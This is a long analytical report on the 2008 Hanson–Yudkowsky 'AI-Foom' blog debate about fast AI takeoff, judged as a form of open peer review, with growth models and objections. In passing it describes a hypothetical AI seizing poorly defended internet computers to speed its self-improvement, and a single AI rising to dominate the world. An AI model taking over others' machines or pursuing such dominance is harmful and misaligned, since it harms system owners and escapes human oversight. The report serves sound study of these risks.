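# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on fast AI takeoff as open peer review

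## The 2008 exchange and what peer review is for

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about what would happen once an AI became good at improving AI. Yudkowsky expected that one such system could very quickly pull far ahead of everything else in the world, an event known as "foom" or a hard takeoff. Hanson thought this very unlikely. No journal had reviewed Yudkowsky's case, so the posts and comments were the closest thing to expert review that it received at the time. This report compares the exchange with peer review to ask how much of a journal's work two informed opponents and a comment section can do.

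### The participants and the blog

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and was a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but he said that on this subject he relied mainly on the work of people who study economic growth. Yudkowsky, who had no doctorate, was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with making advanced AI safe. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and published the posts as an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The most convenient record of the exchange therefore comes from Yudkowsky's employer, though Hanson is a named co-author.

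The blog was about human bias, not AI. According to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, it began in November 2006 as a group blog on how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. It had a few dozen authors, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. nameandnature (2008), a reader who recommended it to friends that October, knew it as the Future of Humanity Institute's blog and had been reading through its archives. Such readers came for the psychology of error. Some also knew about computer chips or economics, but nobody had selected them for that knowledge.

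### How the exchange ran

Hanson later said the debate began in June 2008. That month he posted on what past jumps in economic growth might imply about the next one. Yudkowsky replied on 23 June with what he called a "down payment" on his own views, complaining that it came before the background posts it needed. Hanson answered the same day. Sometime before mid-November, the two also discussed the matter at a conference in Oxford.

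The main run of posts began on 12 November, when Hanson asked readers what it would take to convince them that an imaginary company, UberTool, could improve its own tools so fast that it came to dominate most industries. By 18 November he was pressing Yudkowsky to lay out the analysis behind foom. When Yudkowsky didn't, Hanson summarized the argument for him in a post called "AI Go Foom" and asked whether the summary was close enough to be worth a response. (The ebook dates this post 10 November, which must be a slip, since it opens by quoting the post of the 18th.) Yudkowsky replied with a hurried comment and promised a proper answer in a post. He gave his fullest statement on 1 and 2 December.

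The debate ended in fatigue. On 7 December Hanson began to wrap up, saying the discussion had taken more time than he had planned for or could spare. Yudkowsky wrote the next day that he too felt burned and doubted they would finish. On 11 December he listed his positions without defending them, and the last post of the debate proper followed on the 15th. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new blog, *Less Wrong*. Excluding the two June posts and one from 2010, the debate chapters collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky contain 52 posts, published in under five weeks: 25 by Hanson, 24 by Yudkowsky, two by a guest, Carl Shulman, and one by the economist James Miller.

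Both men had an unusual reason to keep going, because they believed that two rational people should not agree to disagree. That view rests on a theorem about ideal reasoners, which Yudkowsky explained with a coin. Suppose a reasoner you trust says that a fair coin, already tossed, came up heads with 80% probability. That reasoner must have seen evidence favouring heads by four to one, so you should add it to your own, and the reasoner should do the same with yours. Two people who know each other's estimates and still differ must therefore doubt each other's reasoning somewhere. An author and a referee don't have to reach agreement, because an editor decides what happens to the paper. Hanson and Yudkowsky had no editor, and by 10 December Yudkowsky thought that disputes of this kind, traced back far enough, trail off "into psychoanalysis and noise".

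### The claim and the gap

Yudkowsky stated the disputed claim most plainly on 1 December, when he wrote that at some point in the development of AI, "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability". He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting system would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. The main driver would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI's improvements to itself make it better at improving itself further.

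He qualified the timescale twice in the closing days. In a comment on 10 December, he allowed that it could take years to push an AI up to a critical point, with the rapid part coming only afterwards. On the 11th he added that even a foom lasting two years would "carry the weight of the argument". So his argument did not depend on the hours or weeks he expected.

Yudkowsky noted that most people who objected to the scenario objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Hanson divided history into growth modes, long periods such as farming or industry in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate, and he guessed that in the next one it would double every week to month. But he doubted that such growth would stay inside one project instead of spreading through the economy. He thought this depended on two ingredients of an AI system, its architecture and its content. Architecture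 is the most important and least modular part of the design, while content is the many small, modular pieces of knowledge and skill that the system accumulates. Developers can share and trade content, so if progress comes mostly from content, it is hard for one project to get far ahead of the others. One team might still get far ahead if it found a series of powerful architectural insights.

Hanson and Yudkowsky started from a good deal of common ground. In "Setting the Stage", on 18 November, Hanson listed seven points on which he thought they agreed:

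1. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and deserves thought now.
2. There are two feasible routes to it. Programmers might write it directly, using a few big insights and many little ones, or engineers might build emulations ("ems"), working copies of particular human brains run on computers.
3. It will more likely than not arrive within a century, even if progress so far does not strongly suggest the next few decades.
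4. Many people say silly things on the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to try to believe the opposite.
5. Mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies.
6. Long-term historical trends are suggestive about the future, but not strongly so.
7. Some people should be working on how to make machine intelligences "friendly".

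The second point obscures much of the later disagreement, since "a few big and lots of little insights" leaves open which kind matters more. So much agreement also limits the exchange as a review, because Hanson had no reason to attack what he already believed. A critic who doubted the third point would have asked different questions.

Hanson then named their differences. They disagreed modestly about which approach would come first. He thought it would probably be emulations, in about two to six decades, while Yudkowsky favoured direct programming. Their large disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

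Both numbers are Hanson's. In his comment under the post, as the ebook reprints it, Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the 10% figure, but he objects that Hanson gave him too much credit, because the idea of an intelligence explosion came from I. J. Good. But "likely", Yudkowsky's word on 1 December, suggests a figure well above 10%, perhaps above half, so the real gap may have been wider than the one Hanson wrote down. Hanson also didn't attach a date or say how little warning would count as none. Even with those details, the figures would have been hard to test. If foom never happened, that would favour the 1% forecast over the 10% one by only 0.99 to 0.90, whereas if it did happen, that would favour Yudkowsky's forecast by ten to one. Anyone who wanted to know sooner which man was right had to judge the arguments, which is work that scholars normally hand to peer review.

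### The jobs of peer review

*What is open peer review?* (Ross-Hellauer, 2017) describes peer review as the formal quality check on scholarly work, in which other scholars scrutinise a manuscript and their comments help improve it and decide whether it is accepted. Reviewers usually judge whether the work is sound and whether it is new or important enough for the journal, conference or funder. The main formal elements of peer review came into general use in scientific publishing only in the mid-twentieth century.

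It helps here to separate five functions of peer review. Reviewers and editors keep weak or unsuitable work out of a venue so that readers need not sort through it. Reviewers also look for errors, and they force revision, because an author who ignores a serious objection may not get published. Acceptance then certifies to outsiders, who cannot check the reasoning themselves, that competent people have looked at the work. Finally, the process leaves a record of what the critics said, although with a traditional journal hardly anyone sees it because, as Ross-Hellauer notes, most reports stay in the publisher's archive.

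Reviewers can do some of these jobs without doing the others. The journals *PLOS ONE* and *PeerJ*, for example, ask them to judge soundness but not importance. The list lets us ask which of these jobs someone was doing in the blog exchange, regardless of how well formal review does them.

### What was open about it, and what was missing

Scholars use the phrase "open peer review" loosely, though it seems an obvious name for what happened on *Overcoming Bias*. Ross-Hellauer collected 122 definitions and found 22 different combinations of seven traits among them. Ross-Hellauer proposes treating the phrase as an umbrella term for several overlapping ways of opening up review, which a journal can adopt separately.

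| Trait | What it means | Share of definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Open identities | Authors and reviewers know who the others are | 90% |
| Open reports | The reviews appear alongside the work | 59% |
| Open participation | The wider community can contribute | about a third |
| Open pre-review manuscripts | The work is public before formal review begins | 24% |
| Open interaction | Authors and reviewers discuss the work directly | 20% |
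| Open final-version commenting | Readers can comment on the finished version | 5% |
| Open platforms | An organisation other than the publisher runs the review | 2% |

The exchange had the first two. Hanson and Yudkowsky criticised each other under their own names, in posts with the same standing as the ones they were criticising. The record has some gaps, though, because the ebook's editors reprinted only the authors' own comments and linked to the original threads for everyone else's. They also made small updates. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* page lists Yudkowsky's June post as "Optimization and the Singularity", while in the ebook the title ends in "the Intelligence Explosion". That change is harmless, but a historian who wants the 2008 wording will need to check the blog.

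Readers could take part, and a few of them influenced the argument. Michael Vassar commented on how chess players improve with study, and Yudkowsky used the point in his post the next day. Jed Harris, whom Hanson called a chip expert, disputed Yudkowsky's account of how chip designers depend on their own latest chips, and Hanson cited him on 10 December. Each comment had an effect because one of the two debaters took it up. Stevan Harnad, whom Ross-Hellauer quotes, worries that in such schemes nobody can be sure whether self-appointed commentators are qualified specialists, and the blog had no way to resolve this problem.

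The exchange differed most from traditional journal review in its direct interaction. Authors and reviewers at a traditional journal write only to the editor, but here an objection could draw an answer the same day, and the answer a further objection. The work was also public before review, to the extreme that no finished manuscript existed. Hanson was reviewing Yudkowsky's argument while Yudkowsky was still writing it, so he wrote the summary in "AI Go Foom" himself. A journal referee could have sent back such an incomplete case and waited. The ebook is the nearest thing to a final version for later comment, and the LessWrong Wiki lists further posts by both men as late as 2017.

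The seventh trait, a separate organisation to run the review, was absent. The venue was a blog that Yudkowsky and Hanson, his chief critic, largely wrote themselves. The larger gaps were that nobody acted as editor and nobody chose the referees. Without an editor, nobody kept a list of objections, told either man that a point still needed an answer, or issued a decision. Hanson was an able critic, but he was there because he was Yudkowsky's co-blogger and disagreed with him, and he had a rival forecast to defend. On 8 December, near the end of the exchange, the two discussed consulting an outside economist, and Yudkowsky used the word "referee".

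The exchange did some of the jobs of peer review well and others barely or not at all. Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew the subject, searched hard for errors, and left a long public record. Neither could force the other to revise, since a refusal risked only the good opinion of readers. There was hardly any screening, and nobody certified anything. The lack of certification mattered most to the audience because, as Hanson told Yudkowsky, most of the blog's readers were in no position to judge which growth model had the better support.

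### Why it was on a blog

Neither man fully explained why he argued on *Overcoming Bias*, but remarks in Hanson and Yudkowsky explain a good deal. Yudkowsky had already set out his premises there. He had spent many posts developing his own vocabulary for minds and goals, and on 11 December he complained that Hanson had apparently not read all of the relevant ones. A journal article would have had to explain that background or do without it. Yudkowsky also saw the blog as a way to find people. On 5 December he wrote that one strategy was to have "math geniuses" read it at fifteen and then wait a bit, and he saw early signs that this was working.

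On 6 December Yudkowsky wrote that not much changed whenever the institute did what critics said would make it credible, such as writing software or appointing a professor as director of research. He said famous supporters had helped more. Hanson thought that avoiding standard credentials was about the worst way to convince a wide audience. He also said that if Yudkowsky really had found that evolution met no diminishing returns as it enlarged brains, the result seemed "quite publishable", though journals would probably want more analysis.

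Hanson had published less of his own side of the argument than that advice might suggest. The ebook's notes cite two of his papers, one on growth with machine intelligence and one on growth modes, as unpublished manuscripts from 1998.

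## The two arguments put forward for criticism

Even Yudkowsky's December statement relies on premises from posts he had written in June and November, so a critic had to put the argument together from about ten chapters of the ebook by Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson's case was easier to find because he had published an outline in a magazine that June and worked out some of the mathematics ten years earlier.

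### Optimization as search

Yudkowsky's basic concept was the optimization process, by which he meant anything that can find rare, good designs among a huge number of possible ones. He gave the example of a car, whose parts would almost certainly not form a moving vehicle if put together at random, so whatever produced it must have searched the possibilities very effectively. He measured optimization in bits. Random sampling would find a design with forty bits of optimization about once in a trillion tries. Natural selection and human intelligence are both optimization processes, and Yudkowsky wanted to compare them by how well they search, whereas an economist would look at how much they produce.

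Yudkowsky saw two major breaks in the history of search. For billions of years, he wrote, the universe had no cumulative search, because a star that burned unusually long did nothing to make the next star burn longer. That changed with the first replicator, a molecule that copied itself. If such a molecule had one chance in 10^30 of forming and then made ten billion copies, the copying alone would make the pattern ten billion times more common. But Yudkowsky thought the copying errors mattered more, because some faulty copies were better replicators and went on to vary in their turn, which allowed search to build on its own results.

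Human brains were the second break. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Other animals learn too, but their learning is lost when they die, whereas people pass their skills on through language and writing. In a dialogue posted on 23 November, Yudkowsky imagined two observers who had only seen evolution at work, arguing about the new hominids. The Believer's boldest forecast is that brains might one day design a thousand-part machine in as little as a decade. The Skeptic thinks this absurd, although the forecast is actually far too cautious.

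Yudkowsky argued that through all of this, the optimizers hardly changed themselves. Evolution produced better cats without getting much better at producing them, apart from rare exceptions such as the invention of sex, which changed how selection works. People invented science using brains with the same parts as the first farmers' brains. Yudkowsky called this unchanging machinery a protected level. An AI that could rewrite its own code, including the parts that do the thinking, would have no such level, and he expected the result to be a third break.

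### Where the jumps would come from

On 24 and 25 November, Yudkowsky listed five reasons to expect sudden jumps in an AI's ability. The fifth, which he called "magic", was that a smarter mind would probably find shortcuts that nobody can now foresee. His argument relies more on the other four.

A cascade occurs when one development opens the way to the next. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material, and their lines separated only a few million years ago. Yudkowsky guessed that modelling other minds helped our ancestors to model themselves, which led to language, then to politics, and so to more pressure for cleverness. Natural selection need not have become stronger at any stage. Much later, farming had a similar effect, leading to regular trade, debt records and writing.

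In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its next input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. The number k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have levelled off. For an AI, k would be the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky admitted the analogy was inexact, since every fission is alike but a programmer, or an AI, has to think of a new improvement each time.

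Insight is knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Evolution can only produce designs close to existing ones, but someone who understands why a design works can skip most of the nearby designs and go straight to a better one. Yudkowsky therefore expected a particularly large jump once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers.

Recursion begins when someone gives an AI the task of redesigning its own thinking, but Yudkowsky's examples show that the improvements can easily stop. An optimizing compiler, a program that turns other programs into faster machine code, can be run on itself, but it usually speeds itself up once and then stops. Even if a compiler that ran 20% faster could use the saved time to find 20% more improvements, the total gain would go from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never pass 25%, because each round adds only a fifth as much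 as the one before. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules for revising rules. It became champion at a war game called *Traveller*, but its self-improvements soon ran out, which in Yudkowsky's terms means that k was below 1.

Yudkowsky claimed that a self-improving program would either stall or improve explosively. He thought steady, moderate growth was unlikely because it would require diminishing returns to cancel the feedback from self-improvement almost exactly, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

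Yudkowsky drew his main evidence about returns from human evolution. Our brains are only about three times as large as those of a typical primate of our size, and our prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. The later steps towards modern humans also did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. He concluded that natural selection, which has no insight, had met no diminishing returns in brain design up to the human level, and he saw no good reason for an intelligent designer to meet them sooner.

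More hardware could also push an AI over the threshold. Yudkowsky imagined an AI progressing so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. If it took over the poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rented a great many, it could work faster, and each later improvement would apply to far more computing power. He noted that hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

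### Researchers running on their own computers

On 5 December Yudkowsky tried again to explain recursion, using savings as an example. If a friend buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year, his income rises only once. If he reinvests the payments, his wealth grows exponentially. Yudkowsky generalized this change as replacing a process y = F(t), where t is time, with dy/dt = F(y).

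Yudkowsky then applied the rule to computer chips. Intel's engineers already used computers to design new chips, so chip progress was arguably already recursive, but he thought the feedback was weak. He guessed that if the engineers had to use machines ten years out of date, computing power might double every 19 months instead of every 18. With machines from ten years in the future, it might double every 17. But if the engineers, and everyone else on the planet, were emulations running on the chips they produced, faster chips would give them more time to think in every calendar year.

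The mathematics is short. Let t be calendar time and s the researchers' subjective time, meaning the time they experience. Computing power starts at 1 and grows as e^(s/T), where T is the research time needed to multiply it by e, about 2.72. The researchers think as fast as their computers allow, so

ds/dt = e^(s/T).

Moving s to one side gives e^(−s/T) ds = dt. If both clocks start at zero, integrating gives T(1 − e^(−s/T)) = t, and therefore

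s = −T ln(1 − t/T).

As t approaches T, the quantity inside the logarithm approaches zero and s goes to infinity, so the researchers would live through endless time before a fixed calendar date. If computing power doubles every 18 months of research time, T is 1.5/ln 2, or about 2.2 years. The first doubling takes 13 calendar months, the second six and a half, the third a little over three, and all the rest happen before month 26.

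In Yudkowsky's description, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes nine, and so on, for a total of three years. The two versions differ because in his description the researchers stay at their old speed until each doubling is complete, whereas in his equation they speed up continuously.

His notation can also mislead. In the chip model he wrote s for computing speed and y for subjective time, and left out T. In the general rule, however, y stands for both quantities. It is the output in y = F(t), but in dy/dt = F(y) it also replaces time. This makes sense for the chips, since their speed determines how fast subjective time passes for the researchers. In the bond example, the constant changes meaning halfway through, from dollars per year to an interest rate.

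Yudkowsky didn't mean the infinity to be taken literally. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and noted that physics limits how much computation can happen in a finite time. If chip progress stalled for ten years of research time, the emulated engineers would still experience all ten years, though much less calendar time would pass. The model also made minds faster without making them smarter, so it left out what he considered the interesting part. He wanted the model to show how much a strong feedback loop differs from a single boost. Chips six doublings ahead would make the emulated engineers 64 times as fast, whereas he expected much better computers to save the real Intel about a month.

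### Why the gains would stay in one project

None of this yet shows that a single AI would pull ahead, and Yudkowsky turned to that question on 3 December. He thought that most human skills depend on a whole mind working in the background. An AI that could replace a human biologist could probably learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can also make light bulbs. He therefore doubted that the future held many narrow AIs that could match a person only by working together.

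He also thought AIs would find it hard to trade what they knew. In 2008 a programmer could get databases of stored chess games, but not knowledge that would plug into a new chess program. Each program learned in its own internal format, and repeating the learning was usually easier than translating the result. Improvements to the code would be even harder to share, at least until the AIs understood AI theory, and he expected one of them to have taken off by then. Each AI's gains would therefore accumulate within that AI.

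Yudkowsky believed that even if he was wrong and many AIs did share their improvements, humans would still be left behind, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a biological brain. He compared humanity in such an economy to a country that cannot adopt new technologies.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson began from the record of economic growth. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 outline in IEEE Spectrum, starts with diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a huge improvement to one part does little for the whole tractor. An economy has far more parts, and most improvements are small ones made by builders and users. Its growth should therefore be very smooth, and no single technology had a visible effect on world output between 1950 and 2003.

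Over a longer period, Hanson saw a few abrupt changes between long stretches of steady growth:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |
| Next mode | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times, if the pattern holds | – |

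The statistical work behind this was older. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) joined estimates of prehistoric population to estimates of world output and found that three exponential modes described the combined series reasonably well. He sometimes added two earlier modes, for the growth of animal brains and the expansion of the universe, but called these very speculative.

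The forecast in the last row comes from assuming that the next change will resemble the previous two. Hanson estimated the timing similarly. If each mode lasts about as many doublings as the last three did, the next mode was already overdue in 2008. If industry lasts 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the change should come by about 2075. A change as gradual as the Industrial Revolution would give some warning. About three years after growth first looked unusual, the economy would be doubling every year, and within two more years it might be a million times larger.

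The printed numbers are not quite consistent. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives a range of doubling times from about three weeks to three months, not from a week to a month. *Phase Shifts*, an online account of the argument, offers the likely explanation that Hanson expected industrial growth to speed up further, until output doubled about every six years. Dividing six years by the same numbers gives about nine days to five weeks, close to the range he published.

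### What could cause the next jump

Hanson thought only something affecting nearly the whole economy could speed up growth so much. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was then less than a tenth of the American economy. Replacing human labour was a better candidate, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages. Machines able to do most mental work would end the shortage of human labour, the only shortage that had never gone away.

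He had modelled this in the other 1998 paper. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, started from a standard equation for output:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Raising labour by 1% raises output by about α%, and the other exponents work the same way for their inputs. Hanson changed the model so that L includes machines that can do human jobs. As long as such machines cost more than they could earn, nobody builds any, and the supply of labour grows only as fast as the population. Once they are cheap enough, investors build as many as they can profitably employ, and the cost of labour falls along with the price of computers.

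Let a be the growth rate of general technology, h the growth rate of the population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. In the steady state, output then grows at

(a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ) before machines replace human workers, and

(a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ) afterwards.

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. The first formula gives growth of 4.3% a year, so output doubles every 16 years, about as fast as it did at the time. The second gives 45%, so output doubles every 18 months. If only humans could fill some jobs, with a share of 0.05, the doubling time would be 27 months. Hanson's model required machines to be cheap and quick to make, but not smarter than people.

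Hanson considered these estimates conservative because he had held the pace of technical progress fixed however fast the economy grew. In October 1998, Doug Bailey suggested letting the economy affect that pace. Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* that economists agreed less about how to model this effect, and that including it made it easier to get widely varying growth rates.

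The paper includes one example of such a model, in which technology improves with experience. Lowering the labour share only from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there was no steady growth rate, and growth kept accelerating. Hanson had therefore found something like Yudkowsky's explosion in his own equations ten years before the debate, although his involved the whole economy.

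### The emulation scenario

Hanson expected emulations to be the first machines of this kind. To build one, engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record every neuron and its connections, model how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a computer. They wouldn't need a theory of intelligence. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands.

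On 22 November Hanson described how the race to build a brain emulation might go. When a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade. He doubted that the first to succeed could be much more than a year ahead of the next, since there were probably few ways to emulate a brain and news of a success would attract enormous investment. The leaders would then have to make their emulation cheaper, which would take a few important insights and many small improvements. They would start selling copies once these cost well below the wages of some profession, even at the risk of leaking secrets, because the revenue would be too large to refuse.

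Growth would speed up as the emulations worked on better chips and emulations. Hanson expected some people to become vastly richer than others, and he allowed that a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But he didn't expect one project to take over. He thought the size of a leader's advantage depends mainly on how easily others can copy its innovations. Humans gained a vast lead over other animals because chimpanzees had no way to acquire our innovations. The first farmers and industrialists gained much less because their neighbours could learn from them. Hanson expected the next change to resemble the arrival of farming and industry unless something stopped useful knowledge from leaking out of an AI project.

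### How precise the arguments were

Both men therefore expected growth far beyond anything in recorded history, but at different rates. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, which is still slow compared with a takeoff that lasts weeks or hours.

Yudkowsky deliberately gave no growth rate or estimate of k, because he believed nobody could calculate the path of an AI takeoff in advance. He did name some outcomes that he thought shouldn't happen, including an AI that improved itself to the level of a very smart human and then got stuck, and an AI that its programmers pushed smoothly past human level without setting off an intelligence explosion. Either would have counted against his argument, but nobody could test for them in 2008.

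A critic at the time could have checked many of the facts Yudkowsky relied on. Fossils show how fast hominid brains grew, and Lenat could have said why EURISKO stalled. Yudkowsky admitted that he was guessing about Intel and asked anyone who worked there to correct him. The inference from brains to software was much harder to check. Human intelligence may have evolved without diminishing returns, but that is weak evidence about how well a program could improve itself.

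Hanson offered more numbers, and a critic could have checked most of them. An economic historian could have repeated his fit with other estimates of ancient populations, and any economist could have worked through the growth model. But the results were less firm than they looked. The speed-up in his forecast was based on only two earlier jumps. In the growth paper, Hanson had cited his own trend projection as pointing to a doubling time of one to two years, starting around 2025. By 2008 the projected doubling time had fallen to between a week and a month. He acknowledged the uncertainty on 18 November, when he gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

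The main dispute was about locality, meaning whether one AI would leave the rest behind, but the equations on both sides were about speed. Hanson's growth model treats the world as one competitive economy in which investors even out unusual profits, so no project can pull ahead. In Yudkowsky's chip model, everyone on the planet runs on the new chips. Neither model could help a critic decide about locality. Hanson's case there relied on how knowledge had spread among farmers and industrialists, and Yudkowsky's on how little the AI programs of 2008 could share. Anyone who knew the field could have checked Yudkowsky's description of those programs, but not whether later ones would be equally hard to combine.

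## The main objections and how they were answered

Hanson raised his first objection on 12 November, almost three weeks before Yudkowsky stated his claim in full. Since nobody kept a list of open points, an objection might get a reply two weeks later in a post about something else, or get no reply at all.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson presented the objection as a business plan for an imaginary company, UberTool. He noted that tools can improve each other in a loop, as when tool A helps people improve B, B helps with C, and C helps with A. Tools in a tight loop may improve together very quickly, but such bursts usually run out, and he counted at most three in human history that had much effect on the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool would push its tools through such a burst and keep the main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to beat almost everyone.

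The next day he offered a real case. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to strengthen human thinking, with a team that would build tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. His team was skilled, years ahead of everyone else, and worked with what Hanson called the most powerful invention of the century. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a missing idea was to blame. He thought even seeing modern software would not have helped the team much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect more from a small team of AIs or a single AI.

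Yudkowsky found the comparison baffling until he read the opening of Engelbart's 1962 paper, which helped him make more sense of it. He replied on 25 and 26 November that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A word processor makes it easier to cut and paste, but the hard part of writing happens in the brain, where the software can't help. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into dealing with the typewriter, a hoped-for gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. Engelbart's team also took most of its technology from outside. If a group creates 1% of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up the total by only 0.5%. *Seq Rerun Engelbart*, a later discussion page for the post, repeats a summary from the *Less Wrong* wiki that the mouse raised productivity but did little for people's ability to produce further gains.

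In his 25 November post *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky put the advantage from a computer at about 10%. Hanson disputed this figure in a comment, asking whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as recursive, since each new thing people learn to change helps them improve everything else. Yudkowsky answered that by 10% he had meant the gain in intelligence, and that only gains people could reinvest in making still better tools were relevant.

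This answers the Engelbart counterexample. If each improvement led to less than one further improvement, Yudkowsky's theory predicts that the team would stall, and it did. But Yudkowsky chose his percentages decades later, and nobody had measured any of them. He also concedes much of Hanson's point, since both men thought Engelbart depended too heavily on other people's work to pull ahead of them. Yudkowsky said an AI would be different if it could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work. Hanson was asking whether a young AI could do that before its rivals caught up.

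### Whether feedback makes growth explode

In June Hanson had tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. Yudkowsky had written that changes to the process of optimization itself, such as sex or science, begin new epochs in which everything goes faster. Hanson took this as a prediction about when growth should have accelerated, and found that it fit the history poorly. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson thought a more likely cause was networks of specialists, which needed an economy that was already large and dense.

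Yudkowsky replied in November that growth was the wrong thing to measure. He gave the example of a new breed of wolf that hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, the new wolves will replace the old ones and there will be fewer wolves, although evolution has produced a better design. He also denied holding any simple rule that an innovation matters more if it changes the optimizer. Some ordinary innovations have huge effects, he wrote, and growth can accelerate without any recursion because each discovery opens the way to others. Hanson agreed that an innovation's effect depended on far more than whether it changed the optimizer, one of the few points on which their views visibly converged. But Yudkowsky's reply also meant that the timing of past speed-ups could not be evidence for or against his theory. That left him arguing that full recursion would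 be new, so the past could not show its effect.

Hanson returned to the subject on 7 December and objected to the growth mathematics. He argued that dozens of factors usually develop together and many speed each other up, yet the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two factors that reinforce each other and leaves out diminishing returns can derive growth to infinity. In his view, a real foom would need a feedback loop much stronger than everything working against it.

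In Yudkowsky's equation dy/dt = F(y), this is a dispute about the shape of F. If F is proportional to y, growth is exponential. If F is proportional to the square of y, y becomes infinite at a finite date, and if F is proportional to the square root of y, each doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth therefore requires F to stay close to proportional to y, which is why Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI was unlikely to grow steadily. Hanson's evidence was that economies had stayed close to exponential growth for very long periods, despite all their feedback loops. Yudkowsky could answer that growth had been steady because human brains had stayed the same throughout. The economic record could not show which of them was right, because it contained no case in which brains had changed.

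Computer chips came closest to a test, since engineers used computers to design the next chips, and chips had improved at a roughly steady exponential rate for decades. If the engineers' speed depended heavily on having the latest chips, each new generation should have helped them work faster, so a steady rate would mean that the work was getting harder about as quickly as the tools improved. Yudkowsky thought the dependence was weak, in which case the steady rate is weak evidence about diminishing returns. He guessed that using ten-year-old computers, which at the usual pace of improvement would be about a hundred times slower, would slow the engineers' progress by only about 5%.

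Jed Harris, the reader with chip expertise, disagreed in the comments, and Hanson cited him against Yudkowsky on 10 December. Another reader doubted that anyone could place two billion transistors on a chip without using the best current processors. But if each new chip is harder to lay out and check than the one before, engineers may need every improvement in computing just to keep working at the same speed. That would favour Hanson, because the growing difficulty would use up the gains from feedback. Neither debater gave a measurement of the effect. The day after Hanson cited Harris, Yudkowsky listed his conclusions without defending them, and the debate was over within the week. A journal editor would have asked him to answer Harris or drop the example.

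### Architecture or content

Hanson thought the question of locality depended mainly on how powerful architecture is and how quickly people could find insights about it. On 7 December he imagined twenty deep insights in a row, each making an AI twice as effective and so helping it to find the next. Together they would multiply its ability by 2^20, or about a million. Hanson judged this nowhere near enough for one AI to go from insignificance to ruling the world, which he later guessed would take some sixty doublings. A foom, he thought, would require many more such insights, or much stronger ones. In his experience of AI research, he had mostly seen variations on a few old designs, in systems that were short of content.

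The calculation shows how much a theory of insights has to explain, but its units are vague. Nobody could say how to measure a doubling of general ability, or how many doublings separate a chimpanzee from a person. Yudkowsky thought a small change in design could make previously impossible tasks possible, which an average over doublings would not show.

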